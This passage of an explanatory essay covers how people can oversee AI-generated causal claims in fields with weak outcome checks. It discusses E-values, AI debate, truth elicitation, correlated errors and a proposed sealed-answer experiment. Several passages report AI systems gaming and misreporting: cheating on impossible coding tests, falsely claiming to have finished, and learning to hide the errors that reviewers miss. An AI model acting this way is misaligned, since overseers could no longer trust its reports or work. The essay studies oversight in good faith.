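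The library also contains results on what the data imply without that assumption. The economist Charles Manski worked out the limits by considering the worst cases. If the 1,000 untreated people had taken the treatment, all of them might have died, or none. With everyone treated, the death rate would therefore be between 80/2,000 = 4% and 1,080/2,000 = 54%. With nobody treated, it would be between 170/2,000 = 8.5% and 1,170/2,000 = 58.5%. So

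lowest possible effect = 4 − 58.5 = −54.5 percentage points

highest possible effect = 54 − 8.5 = +45.5 percentage points

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death, these limits are always 100 points apart and always include zero. An analyst who reports a narrower range must have made further assumptions.

### How wrong would an assumption have to be?

For unrecorded confounders, a common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It builds on Cornfield's argument about smoking. If a hidden factor multiplies the risk of death by r and is k times as common in one group as in the other, the largest ratio of death rates that it can create is

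r × k / (r + k − 1)

The E-value is the strength that the factor needs when r and k are equal. Setting both to E, and the largest ratio to the observed one, RR, gives E² = RR × (2E − 1). The solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The formula needs a ratio above 1. The treatment appears to reduce deaths, so the reviewer divides the untreated death rate by the treated one, which gives 17/8 = 2.125:

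E = 2.125 + √(2.125 × 1.125) ≈ 3.7

A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole difference if it multiplied the risk of death by about 3.7 and was about 3.7 times as common among the untreated. A factor that is stronger in one respect can be weaker in the other, so one that multiplied the risk by ten would need to be only 2.4 times as common. For poor habits both figures were four, just enough to explain the difference. For the ninefold difference in lung cancer between smokers and non-smokers, the E-value is about 17.5.

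The reviewer should also allow for chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of 2.125 starts at about 1.65, which has an E-value of 2.7. A factor of that strength would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect.

Anyone can calculate an E-value from two death rates. A journal that received a thousand AI-generated papers could calculate one for each, then start by reviewing the papers whose results a weak unmeasured confounder could explain away. But the E-value covers only confounding. The apparent benefit in the early hormone studies has an E-value of about 2.7, which doesn't account for the bias from starting follow-up late.

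### Are the assumptions true?

The E-value shows how strong a hidden factor must be to explain away a result, but not whether one exists. Two hypothetical studies with the same death counts as the treatment paper would both have an E-value of 3.7. In the first, a factory fire left half of a country's towns without the treatment for several years, and which towns went without depended only on which warehouse supplied them. In the second, people chose whether to take it. It is hard to think of anything deadly that would be 3.7 times as common in the towns that lost their supply, but in the second study, poor habits among the untreated are an obvious candidate.

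To tell the two studies apart, the reviewer has to know how people came to take the treatment, how they differed from those who did not, and how much those differences affect the risk of death.

An AI analyst may have far more knowledge than a human reviewer of the published research on these questions, but less of how a particular set of records was produced. For example, a clinic's nurses may have given the first appointments to patients who seemed strong enough for the treatment. Even if no document mentions this, a reviewer can telephone a nurse and ask. A reviewer with less medical knowledge than the AI analyst can therefore still find the fact that matters, although it is difficult to know what to ask.

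### When the author knows more than the reviewer

A second AI system could review the assumptions, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Tan and Syrgkanis cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers up to 82% of the time and detected the fabrication at rates close to chance. In the immigration experiment, AI and human reviewers passed most of the reports, regardless of the reports' conclusions. A missing confounder may be even harder to detect than a fabrication, because the data are real and nothing in the paper contradicts them.

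People tend to trust an AI system's answers too much, even when they check the answers themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each, on surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and knew that it was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into.

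GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. A common explanation was that they had found nothing to contradict it.

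Finding no contradiction is a good reason for confidence only if the research would probably have turned one up. A reviewer of the treatment paper might search for evidence that lifestyle differs between the groups, find none because nobody had ever looked, and feel reassured. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions for research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may suggest better lines of research, but they are also right more often, which gives people less reason to suspect any particular answer.

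Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which people with an unreliable AI assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. On the general knowledge questions, participants who got the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant than those who got it wrong. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy works only as long as people know some things that the assistant does not. It would not explain the timed reading test, where people also did better with help.

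Reviewers can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most oversight experiments measure whether judges reject flawed answers, but few measure whether they find the flaw. A reviewer who rejects the treatment paper because its sample is too small would accept the same paper if it covered two million people. *FindTheFlaws* provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban in which experts have marked the errors. Researchers could build a similar collection for causal claims by taking analyses whose results match a trial's and deleting an important confounder from the data.

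Adding reviewers helps less if they all notice the same things. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both content and wording. Overlap also rose among reviews that an AI detector did not flag. The study does not establish that AI caused the change.

### Debate between AI systems

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way for a person to supervise AI systems that know more than she does. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and the person decides which is right. She doesn't have to find errors in the arguments herself, because each system has a reason to point out the other's. Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

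On the treatment paper, one system would argue that the treatment saves lives and the other that something else explains the difference. The judge can require the critic to name a confounder and estimate its strength. Suppose the critic proposes poverty, which it claims doubles the risk of death and is twice as common among the untreated. The defender replies that such a factor could produce a ratio of at most 4/3, far below 2.125, and the judge can check the arithmetic. The critic then proposes poor habits, which it claims quadruple the risk of death and are four times as common among the untreated. A factor that strong could explain the whole ratio, so the dispute now depends on whether poor habits are four times as common among the untreated, which a survey of a few hundred patients could answer.

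Nobody can check that no confounder remains, but a debate between two AI systems can turn that assumption into a narrower question that someone can check. This fails if neither system raises lifestyle as a possible confounder, or if all the patients died decades ago and nobody can survey them. The judge should therefore be free to conclude that the data can't settle the question, an option that a contest between two answers tends to leave out.

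Experiments on debate are mildly encouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser. But the researchers had assigned that adviser the wrong answer half the time, and few people would consult an adviser that is wrong so often. In their study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than by consulting a leading AI model that argued for the answer it favoured.

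Their preliminary experiment included a very simple form of debate. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports newer experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, designed so that judges did not already know the answers. Debate made people's judgements more accurate, especially among people with lower confidence. Weaker AI judges did not improve comparably in most settings, and in some they became less accurate. This is a reason to have people judge debates, although the set of discoveries is small and each has a known answer.

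The benefit may also shrink as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but success rates in all four games fell as the AI system became stronger.

### Eliciting the truth without labels

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity for signs of what it represents as true. If the model has learned that a treatment is useless, researchers might be able to detect this even without correct answers to train on. They look for a pattern in the activity that has the logical properties of truth, such as giving opposite scores to a statement and its negation.

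*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods under more realistic conditions than earlier studies and found none reliable. When political statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods identified the leaning instead of the accuracy. The methods were often at least as confident about statements of political values, which have no factual answer, as about school mathematics. One method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

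Both problems could affect causal claims. A model may represent "most economists believe this" more prominently than "this is true", and many causal questions have no answer in the available records. The tests used older Llama models, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their data were unrealistic. They also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

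### Errors that escape reviewers

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that errors in AI-generated research will be harder to catch than errors in human research. It is about research into whether AI systems are safe, but much of its argument applies wherever people cannot compare claims with outcomes.

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which improves the work when people judge it well. The main concern is that when people judge badly, a system can learn to avoid the errors they notice and keep making the ones they miss.

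Suppose an AI analyst writes 1,000 papers. 100 have a coding error, and another 100 omit an important confounder. Reviewers catch 90% of the coding errors and 10% of the missing confounders, and never reject a correct paper. After more training on reviewers' decisions, the analyst stops making coding errors, but half of the papers that would have had one now omit an important confounder instead.

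| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a coding error | 100 | 0 |
| Papers with a missing confounder | 100 | 150 |
| Papers that reviewers reject | 100 | 15 |
| Wrong papers among those accepted | 100 of 900 (11%) | 135 of 985 (14%) |

Reviewers now reject 1.5% of papers instead of 10%, but a slightly larger share of accepted papers is wrong. Training on approval does not always raise that share, which would have fallen to 9% if the number of missing confounders had stayed at 100. In either case, a low rejection rate is poor evidence of quality.

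The paper gives other reasons for concern. AI systems may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. The systems can also produce research faster than people can review it, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Current AI errors are often easy to catch, but the paper cites tests suggesting that misbehaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Estimating an effect that the data cannot determine is also impossible, and a false claim of success there would be much harder to expose than one about code that doesn't run.

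The argument is less worrying where there is time to find mistakes. According to the paper, later research does correct many undetected errors, though this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. The paper treats AI safety as a special case because acting on one wrong conclusion could be catastrophic.

### How much a hundred analyses are worth

A reader might hope that 100 analyses would make up for the weakness of each one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI-generated results may share errors, because the agents have the same training and use similar methods. Averaging cancels independent errors but leaves shared ones in place. If n analyses are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, they carry the same weight as

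n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent analyses. With 100 analyses and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2.

| Correlation between errors | 10 analyses | 100 analyses | 1,000 analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If 100 estimates each have a typical error of 2 percentage points, someone who assumes the errors are independent will expect the average to be off by about 0.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by about 1.4 points, seven times as much.

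The correlation between the analyses' errors is hard to measure, because nobody can calculate an error without knowing the true effect. Agreement among the analyses does not show how correlated their errors are. A reviewer can estimate the correlation from calibration cases with known answers, but it may be different on questions that no trial can answer.

### Different models, different data and opposite biases

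Reducing the correlation between the analyses' errors helps far more than adding analyses. The simplest way is to use models from different companies, which removes errors specific to one model. But these models learn from much the same literature, and none of them can adjust for a factor that nobody recorded.

Suppose that 0.1 of the 0.5 correlation comes from using the same model and 0.4 from using the same records. With 100 unrelated models, the correlation would fall to 0.4, and the 100 analyses would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. With one model and 100 sets of records whose confounding was unrelated, the correlation would fall to 0.1, and the analyses would be equivalent to about 9 independent ones. But such records are hard to find, because healthy people take more vitamins in most countries.

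Epidemiologists compare results from methods that have different biases, preferably biases that run in opposite directions. They call this triangulation. For example, researchers might compare people who chose to take a drug with people who did not, and find that the death rate was 6 percentage points lower among users. The users were probably healthier to begin with, so this comparison should exaggerate the benefit. The researchers then look at hospitals where doctors reserve the drug for the sickest patients, and find that the death rate was 2 points lower among users. This comparison should understate the benefit. If the researchers are right about both biases, and the drug works equally well in both settings, it reduces the death rate by between 2 and 6 points.

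If the second comparison had found 1 point more deaths among users, the range would have included zero, meaning the drug might be useless. Repeating the first comparison a thousand times would not have revealed that possibility.

In 2011 Marie-Jo Brion and colleagues used a related approach to study breastfeeding. Better-off mothers in Britain were more likely to breastfeed, but in Pelotas, a Brazilian city, breastfeeding had little connection with income. Children who had been breastfed for longer had higher IQs in both places, but lower blood pressure and body mass index only in Britain. This suggests that breastfeeding raises IQ and that social class explains the other two associations. A trial in Belarus that randomly assigned hospitals to promote breastfeeding had already found similar results when the children were about six. The trial supports their conclusion, but they could have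 known its results before doing their study.

Triangulation by opposite biases requires the reviewer to know the direction of each bias, which is a weaker assumption than that no confounder remains. She still needs subject knowledge, but sometimes only a little. For the hospital comparison, she could ask whether patients who received the drug were sicker on admission. An AI analyst might choose two comparisons that share a bias, so someone else should write down the expected directions before seeing any results.

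### Hubinger's account of scientific progress

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, points out that scientists have repeatedly established truths nobody knew beforehand. He asks what led people to find and share them, hoping to train AI systems in a similar way.

Part of his answer is that some ideas solve practical problems or predict experiments correctly, and others do not. But he notes that many fields make progress without new experimental results. He is sceptical of peer review because it rewards people for pleasing reviewers, which he partly blames for p-hacking. He gives more credit to people who work on a problem in good faith for a long time and share what they find. The epidemiologists who followed smokers for years fit that description.

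Good faith is hard to confirm in an AI system and is not guaranteed in people. Some researchers replied to Hubinger that academic pressure had made their colleagues less candid, for example by omitting their real reasons for choosing a method.

Hubinger also favours markets, because they reward people for good ideas before everyone else sees their value. In the AI version, developers would train one system to make forecasts and reward others for arguments that change those forecasts. Some forecasts must eventually be checked against an outcome. Otherwise, a system can do well by predicting what the others will believe, even when they are all wrong. One researcher who works on such markets suggested that testing a small share of the claims might be enough to prevent this, but had not yet tried it. For the treatment paper, a market could base its rewards on the survey of patients' habits, which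 could be ready within weeks.

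## Are these fields the first to lose meaningful oversight?

People have meaningful oversight of an AI system's causal claims if they can detect wrong claims often enough, and early enough, to change which claims others believe and act on. A reviewer who finds an error ten years after a government acted on it corrects the record too late to have overseen the decision.

There is a case that epidemiology, macroeconomics, ecology, climate attribution and history will lose this oversight before other fields do. It has four premises:

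1. AI systems will become better than experts at causal analysis in these fields.
2. Outcome checks in these fields are missing or come too late.
3. Process checks weaken as AI systems get further ahead of the people who review them.
4. Other fields will keep their outcome checks for longer.

Nobody appears to have made the whole argument that these five fields will be the first to lose meaningful oversight, but parts of it have supporters. Anthropic researchers studying whether AI agents can correct faults such as deception in other models expect agents to become superhuman at various intellectual tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that errors in AI-generated research will become harder to find, though its subject is AI safety research. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that work costs more to check the longer it takes to learn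 whether it was right, but they are writing about the economy in general. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares fields by how people evaluate research in them.

Some arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Suppose outcomes expose a share o of wrong claims in time, and reviewers who examine the reasoning catch a share p of the rest. Then

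share of wrong claims caught = o + (1 − o) × p

Suppose outcomes reveal 50% of wrong claims about drugs and 5% of wrong claims about interest rates. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors that outcomes miss, people catch 80% of wrong claims about drugs and 62% of those about interest rates. If AI systems then get so far ahead that reviewers catch only 20% of the errors that outcomes miss, the totals fall to 60% and 24%. The totals were fairly close at first because reviewers caught many of the errors in both fields. But reviewers may not fall behind at the same time in every field. If they fall behind ten years later in macroeconomics, it could be among the last fields to lose meaningful oversight.

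### Checkable answers and AI ability

Developers train language models partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, rewarding correct answers so that the model produces them more often. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this method is especially useful in mathematics and coding, while subjective or context-dependent tasks still require human feedback. No computer can check an estimate of how much an interest rate rise increased unemployment. AI systems may therefore improve more slowly at causal analysis than at mathematics, and overtake experts in that field later.

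AI agents can improve quickly when success is a number. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, teams of Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's answers. Their score was

performance gap recovered = (score achieved − weak model's score) / (score when trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap. Methods tuned by people recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic points out that most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has no such score. Agents that studied monetary policy for 800 hours could run just as many analyses, but they would have no score for measuring which one came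 closest to the truth.

Skills learned on checkable problems may still carry over to other work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, using a program to check its answers. They trained another on open-ended chat requests, using rewards from a second model that predicted how much people would like each answer.

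| Test | Before training | After checked mathematics | After chat with predicted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The mathematics training improved the open-ended answers less than half as much as the chat training did. Even without an answer key, the chat training improved mathematics performance almost as much as the mathematics training did. The lack of an answer key may therefore limit AI systems less than one would expect. However, the models were small, and none of the tests involved causal analysis.

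The open-ended test also does not measure truth, because another language model picks the better of two answers, and an answer can win by being more convincing without being more accurate. This matters because persuasive ability may not lag. Even when developers cannot easily find out whether an estimate of a policy's effect is right, they can always ask readers whether it convinced them and train on the replies.

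Some evidence of this comes from people who use AI systems for research. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. His evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer the newest models. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems he described would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

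So oversight fails once an AI analyst becomes better at hiding weak analyses, deliberately or not, than reviewers are at spotting them, even if the AI has not surpassed the experts. An analyst that was right 60% of the time could already cause this failure if it wrote every paper equally well.

Developers can also create some answer keys for causal analysis by simulating records with a known effect, or by using trials that finished after a model's training data ends. But a model trained on simulations learns to handle only the kinds of confounding that their designers thought of, and most suitable trials are in medicine. AI ability may therefore grow fastest in epidemiology, where outcome checks are also best, and slowest in history, where they are worst. If so, the five fields would differ less than their outcome checks alone suggest.

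### How late is too late?

Researchers can check more claims against outcomes than the argument implies. They run trials of many treatments, compare climate projections with later temperatures and watch market prices respond to a central bank's decisions within minutes. They cannot check in this way how one interest rate decision affected output, or what would have happened in 1914 without the assassination.

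Many other checks exist but take years. Catalini and colleagues write the cost of verifying a piece of work as

cost = w × t / S

where w is the value of an expert's time, t is how long the truth takes to appear, and S is her experience. They count the whole delay because someone bears the risk of an undiscovered error throughout it. With the same expert, a claim that takes two years to test costs 24 times as much to verify as one that takes a month. An expert with twice the experience can better anticipate the outcome, which halves the cost, but if her time is also worth twice as much, the cost is unchanged. When AI systems can do a task cheaply but verifying the work costs more than it is worth, firms have an incentive to use the work unchecked.

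Catalini and colleagues assume the formula in this theoretical model instead of estimating it from data. The model fits urgent decisions better than claims that people use repeatedly. If an estimate of the effect of interest rates takes two years to test, the result comes too late for this recession but may be in time for the next one.

Delay is a bigger problem for AI analysts than for human ones because AI models change so fast. An economist's judgment usually changes little between her forties and her fifties, so her earlier predictions are still evidence of how good it is. But if developers replace an AI model every six months and outcomes take two years, the newest model with a full record will be four versions old.

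### Reviewers with AI tools and plain assumptions

Whether process checks weaken as the gap in ability grows depends on the check. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games. Success rates fell as the AI system became stronger, but the games differed greatly. In debates about questions from a standard test, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, and stronger judges were more accurate. In a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, greater ability helped the hider more than the searcher. Stronger hiders were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they were no better at disguising it.

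All the supervisors in these games were language models, so we can't infer from the results how well people would do. But the results suggest that reviewers can reduce the effect of the gap by choosing checks that give a more capable author little advantage.

Reviewers also gain from AI progress. A referee can now have an AI system rerun the code, try hundreds of alternative analyses and test dozens of negative controls, which few referees would have had time to do by hand. However, Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model, used as a reviewer, gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work but was much more likely to miss cheating unless he told it what kind to look for.

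AI systems are also less likely to rely on arguments people can't follow in causal research than in some other kinds of research, because causal claims rest on identifying assumptions about how the world works, which an author can usually state in ordinary language. "The nurses did not choose who got the treatment" and "The central bank knew nothing about the coming recession that private forecasters did not know" are both easy to understand. A nurse can say whether the first is true, though only a few people were in a position to judge the second. A journal or ministry could refuse any causal claim whose assumptions the author can't state this plainly. It would reject some correct analyses, but its reviewers would always know which assumptions they were being asked to accept.

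Process checks could also weaken even if AI made no further progress. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people learn to review work by doing it, and stop learning once AI does it for them. It asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose her sense of when an omission is strategic. Catalini and colleagues add that firms that automate junior work also remove the training that produced senior experts. Neither source measures how quickly skills fade. Epidemiologists could counter the problem by practising on old trials with the results hidden, much as pilots train in simulators.

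### Fields with even fewer outcome checks

Whether these fields will be first depends on what they are compared with. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work scored by a metric | See whether a number improves | Training a language model to predict text more accurately |
| Ordinary empirical science | Interpret experiments and test predictions, sometimes with the help of mathematics | Physics and biology |
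| Conceptual work | Think and argue about it, with no answer to look up afterwards | Philosophy, speculation about the distant future, some political debates |

He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating empirical science and a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example of how science corrects itself. For decades, nineteenth-century physicists widely and wrongly believed that light waves travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 gave them reason to doubt this, and they abandoned the idea only after Einstein's theory of 1905.

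The five fields fall between empirical science and conceptual work. Carlsmith names economics as one of the harder sciences to evaluate because economists often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to existing data. Still, economists can collect new data or find a policy change that distinguishes between two theories. A philosopher who asks whether future people's welfare should count as much as that of people alive today has no comparable test.

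Some long-range strategy and AI safety research has the same problem. Carlsmith's examples include work on threats that nobody can yet test and overall plans for building advanced AI safely. If oversight disappears first where outcome checks are weakest, conceptual work should lose it before epidemiology or even macroeconomics. AI systems may take longer to surpass experts at conceptual work, but in 2025 Carlsmith already considered them better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. It is also hard to say what philosophers would lose if oversight disappeared, because they have always disagreed about which of their colleagues are right.

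Oversight may also vary more within a field than between fields. Catalini and colleagues note that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, where they could check the result in seconds. An engineer who asks an AI system to plan a ten-year project may wait longer to learn whether it was right than an epidemiologist who asks it to compare two common drugs. At most, the argument supports the claim that these fields will probably lose oversight earlier than most laboratory sciences. They probably will not be the first of all fields to lose it.

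### How good was oversight before AI?

One objection is that these fields had little oversight to lose. According to one later correction, economists' published estimates of the effect of interest rates on output were about four times too large on average. Many epidemiologists believed for years that hormone therapy prevented heart disease. People made these errors and other people reviewed their work, so a fair test would compare oversight of AI analysts with oversight of human experts.

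The comparison should count how many wrong claims reviewers accept as well as how many they catch. Suppose 40 of every 100 papers by human researchers are wrong and reviewers catch 12 of those. They accept 88 papers, of which 28 (32%) are wrong. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 AI-generated papers are wrong and reviewers catch 2. They accept 98, of which 18 (18%) are wrong. Reviewers catch only 10% of the wrong AI-generated papers, compared with 30% of the wrong human ones, but readers are better informed because a smaller share of the accepted papers is wrong.

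But if 60 of the AI papers are wrong and reviewers again catch one in ten, they accept 94 papers, of which 54 (57%) are wrong. The reviewers rejected 2 papers in one case and 6 in the other, which is little evidence for deciding whether to trust the rest. The objection is right that AI could improve these fields even as oversight weakens, but people would need calibration or other outside evidence to know whether it had.

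Carlsmith points out that we often have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do good research, and that similar evidence about an AI system may be harder to get. A colleague who is trying to do good research can still be wrong, but some kinds of misleading work are less likely.

### Controlling what people do with a claim

People who cannot tell whether a claim is true can still oversee how it is used. Suppose an AI analyst concludes that starting school an hour later would raise exam results, and nobody can find a fault in the analysis or be confident that it has none. A government can try the change in 50 schools picked at random from 100. If results don't improve, it can go back to the old timetable.

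Reversible trials are useful partly because they provide an outcome check that would otherwise be missing. Governments can often get this check even when they plan to introduce a policy everywhere. If a country has to introduce a benefit region by region, it can choose the order at random and compare regions that already have the benefit with those still waiting.

The evidence a decision requires also depends on what a mistake would cost. If a policy brings a benefit B when the claim is right and a loss L when it is wrong, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability that the claim is right exceeds

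L / (B + L)

If a policy has a benefit of 4 and a loss of 1, a probability above 0.2 is enough to justify it, but if the loss is 36, the probability must exceed 0.9. A government that cannot justify a probability above 0.5 could reasonably go ahead with the first policy but not the second. Hill reasoned similarly when he asked for much stronger evidence before making people stop smoking than before restricting a drug for morning sickness.

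*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much people achieve. The paper applies the idea to AI companies' own research, but it also applies to sciences that cannot run the experiment. Reviewers in these fields may be unable to achieve more oversight, but a government can reduce the amount needed by choosing policies that do little damage if the AI's claim is wrong.

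Whoever decides also needs a reason to be careful. Suppose a check costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of preventing a $5 million loss. It saves $500,000 on average, so it is worth doing. But a consultant who would bear only a tenth of the loss expects to save $50,000, less than the check costs, and will skip it. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will do too little checking whenever others bear most of the cost of their errors, and they recommend liability rules and compulsory insurance. A ministry could apply this by paying part of a consultant's fee only after the results of a pilot are in.

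These safeguards do not work everywhere. A central bank can reverse a rate rise but not the bankruptcies it caused, and it cannot raise rates in a random half of the country. In ecology, nobody can reverse an extinction. High standards of evidence also block correct claims, and some people who waited for certainty about smoking died of lung cancer. People can also lose oversight of how causal claims are used, for example if an AI system chooses the policies, designs the pilots and judges the results.

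### The five fields compared

The table lists the checks each field would still have if reviewers could no longer judge an AI analyst's reasoning. The fields run from most checks to fewest.

| Field | Checks on truth that survive | Claims they miss | Control over use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | Trials of treatments; negative controls | Effects of diet or pollution over a lifetime | Good for treatments, which doctors can introduce gradually and withdraw |
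| Climate attribution | Laboratory physics; comparison of models with observed weather | Local storms and places with poor records | Mixed: heat warnings are cheap to change, but sea walls are not |
| Ecology | Experiments on plots; measurements before and after a change | Slow effects across whole landscapes | Good for restoration, which can start at a few sites, but poor where a species could die out |
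| Macroeconomics | Market reactions; forecasts that rule out some models | Size of a policy's effect on the whole economy | Limited: policies are reversible, but their effects may last |
| History | Documents that confirm or refute a step in an explanation | What would have happened otherwise | Hard to assess, because few decisions depend openly on one historical claim |

Epidemiology ranks highest mainly because researchers can run new trials when a claim matters enough, and because a reviewer can use negative controls without understanding the original analysis. Someone who cares most about diet could reasonably rank epidemiology below climate attribution. For large heatwaves, climate scientists can rely on physical laws that do not depend on the AI analyst, but they would lose some of this advantage by replacing physical models with neural ones that nobody can test in a different climate.

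Ecologists can at least run small experiments, while macroeconomists have few ways to test a claim about a whole country. Historical claims are the hardest to check because no document can show what would have happened without the supposed cause. But AI systems may surpass historians later than economists, because history has so few answers to train them on. Macroeconomics could then be the first of the five fields to lose oversight. The loss would probably do more harm there because central banks have to make decisions every few weeks.

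This order is a judgement, and no one has measured how quickly reviewers lose ground in any of the five fields.

### An experiment with sealed answers

Researchers could measure the loss of oversight by asking reviewers to judge AI causal claims whose true answers are sealed, then repeating the test with increasingly capable AI systems. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says tasks for measuring oversight should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to judge directly, and have known answers. Such tasks are rare because a real question that people can't judge usually has no known answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using research completed after an AI system's training cutoff, or tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot.

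To test causal claims, an organiser could extend the sealed estimates proposed for drug trials to randomised policy pilots as well. Five AI models, from an old one to the newest, would each write a paper on every question defending its estimate. Human teams would do the same for some questions as a baseline. The organiser would fix a margin in advance and count a claim as right if its estimate fell within that margin of the experimental result.

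Reviewers would not know who wrote each paper. Each would read one paper per question, estimate the probability that its claim was right, and name its most serious fault. The organiser would randomly assign reviewers to receive the paper alone, the paper with AI tools, or the paper with both AI tools and the results of negative controls. Comparing these groups would show which checks still help when the author is far more capable than the reviewer.

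A better score than accuracy is how often a reviewer gives a right claim a higher probability than a wrong one when the organiser picks one of each at random. A reviewer who can't tell them apart scores 50%, however good the AI model is. Her accuracy, however, could rise without any contribution from her. If the old model is right 60% of the time and the newest 90%, a reviewer who accepts every claim will go from 60% to 90% accuracy. If the better score fell from 75% for the old model to 55% for the newest, reviewers would have lost most of their ability to tell right claims from wrong ones. If it stayed at 75%, that would be good evidence against the premise that process checks weaken as the gap grows.

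Better AI models make the experiment harder because they produce fewer wrong claims. With 200 questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gives reviewers only 20 wrong claims to find. If they catch about half, the standard error of their catch rate is 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 would take about 1,000 questions, far more than there are suitable experiments in a year. The organiser could add simulated records with known effects, or ask an AI system to plant errors in correct papers. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the organiser should report results for the two separately.

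The experiment could compare drugs, job programmes and changes in school policy to see whether reviewers' ability to check AI claims declines faster where they have less experience of known results. It could not include questions that no trial can answer, such as the effects of interest rates, but if the decline were similar in all three fields, it would be more reasonable to expect the same for those questions.

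The organiser should hold the first round while reviewers can still do reasonably well, because a decline is hard to measure without a starting point. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current AI models are doing by reviewing it directly. This claim is about the models' behaviour, though. Reviewers can understand every step of an analysis and still miss a confounder, and the first round would show how often that happens.
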